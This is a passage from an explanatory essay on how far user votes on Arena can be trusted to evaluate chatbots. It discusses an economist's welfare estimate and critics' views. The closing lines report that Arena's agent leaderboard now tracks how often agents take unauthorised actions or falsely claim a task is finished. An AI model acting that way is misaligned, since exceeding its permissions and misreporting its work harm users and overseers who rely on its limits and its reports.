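Voters also know what they wanted from their own question, while a hired annotator or a language model has to guess. When the task is to rewrite an awkward email, the person who has to send it is the best available judge. The economist Caoui estimated from Arena data that 61% of the average user's welfare gain from better chatbots comes from improvements in the models' intelligence, rising to 71% for coding. If that is right, voters respond mostly to substance. But Caoui infers users' welfare from their choices, so a convincing wrong answer would count as a benefit.

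Singh and colleagues criticise Arena sharply, but in a conference presentation of their work they called large-scale evaluation by users a valuable signal when "done right". Votes are more trustworthy when users can see for themselves whether an answer helped them than when checking it takes expertise or time.

Arena has begun to collect other kinds of evidence for the second sort of task. Its leaderboard for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, opened in June 2026 and uses signals such as whether people download the finished files or have to repeat a request. In October 2026 it added an index of how often agents take unauthorised actions or falsely report finishing a job.
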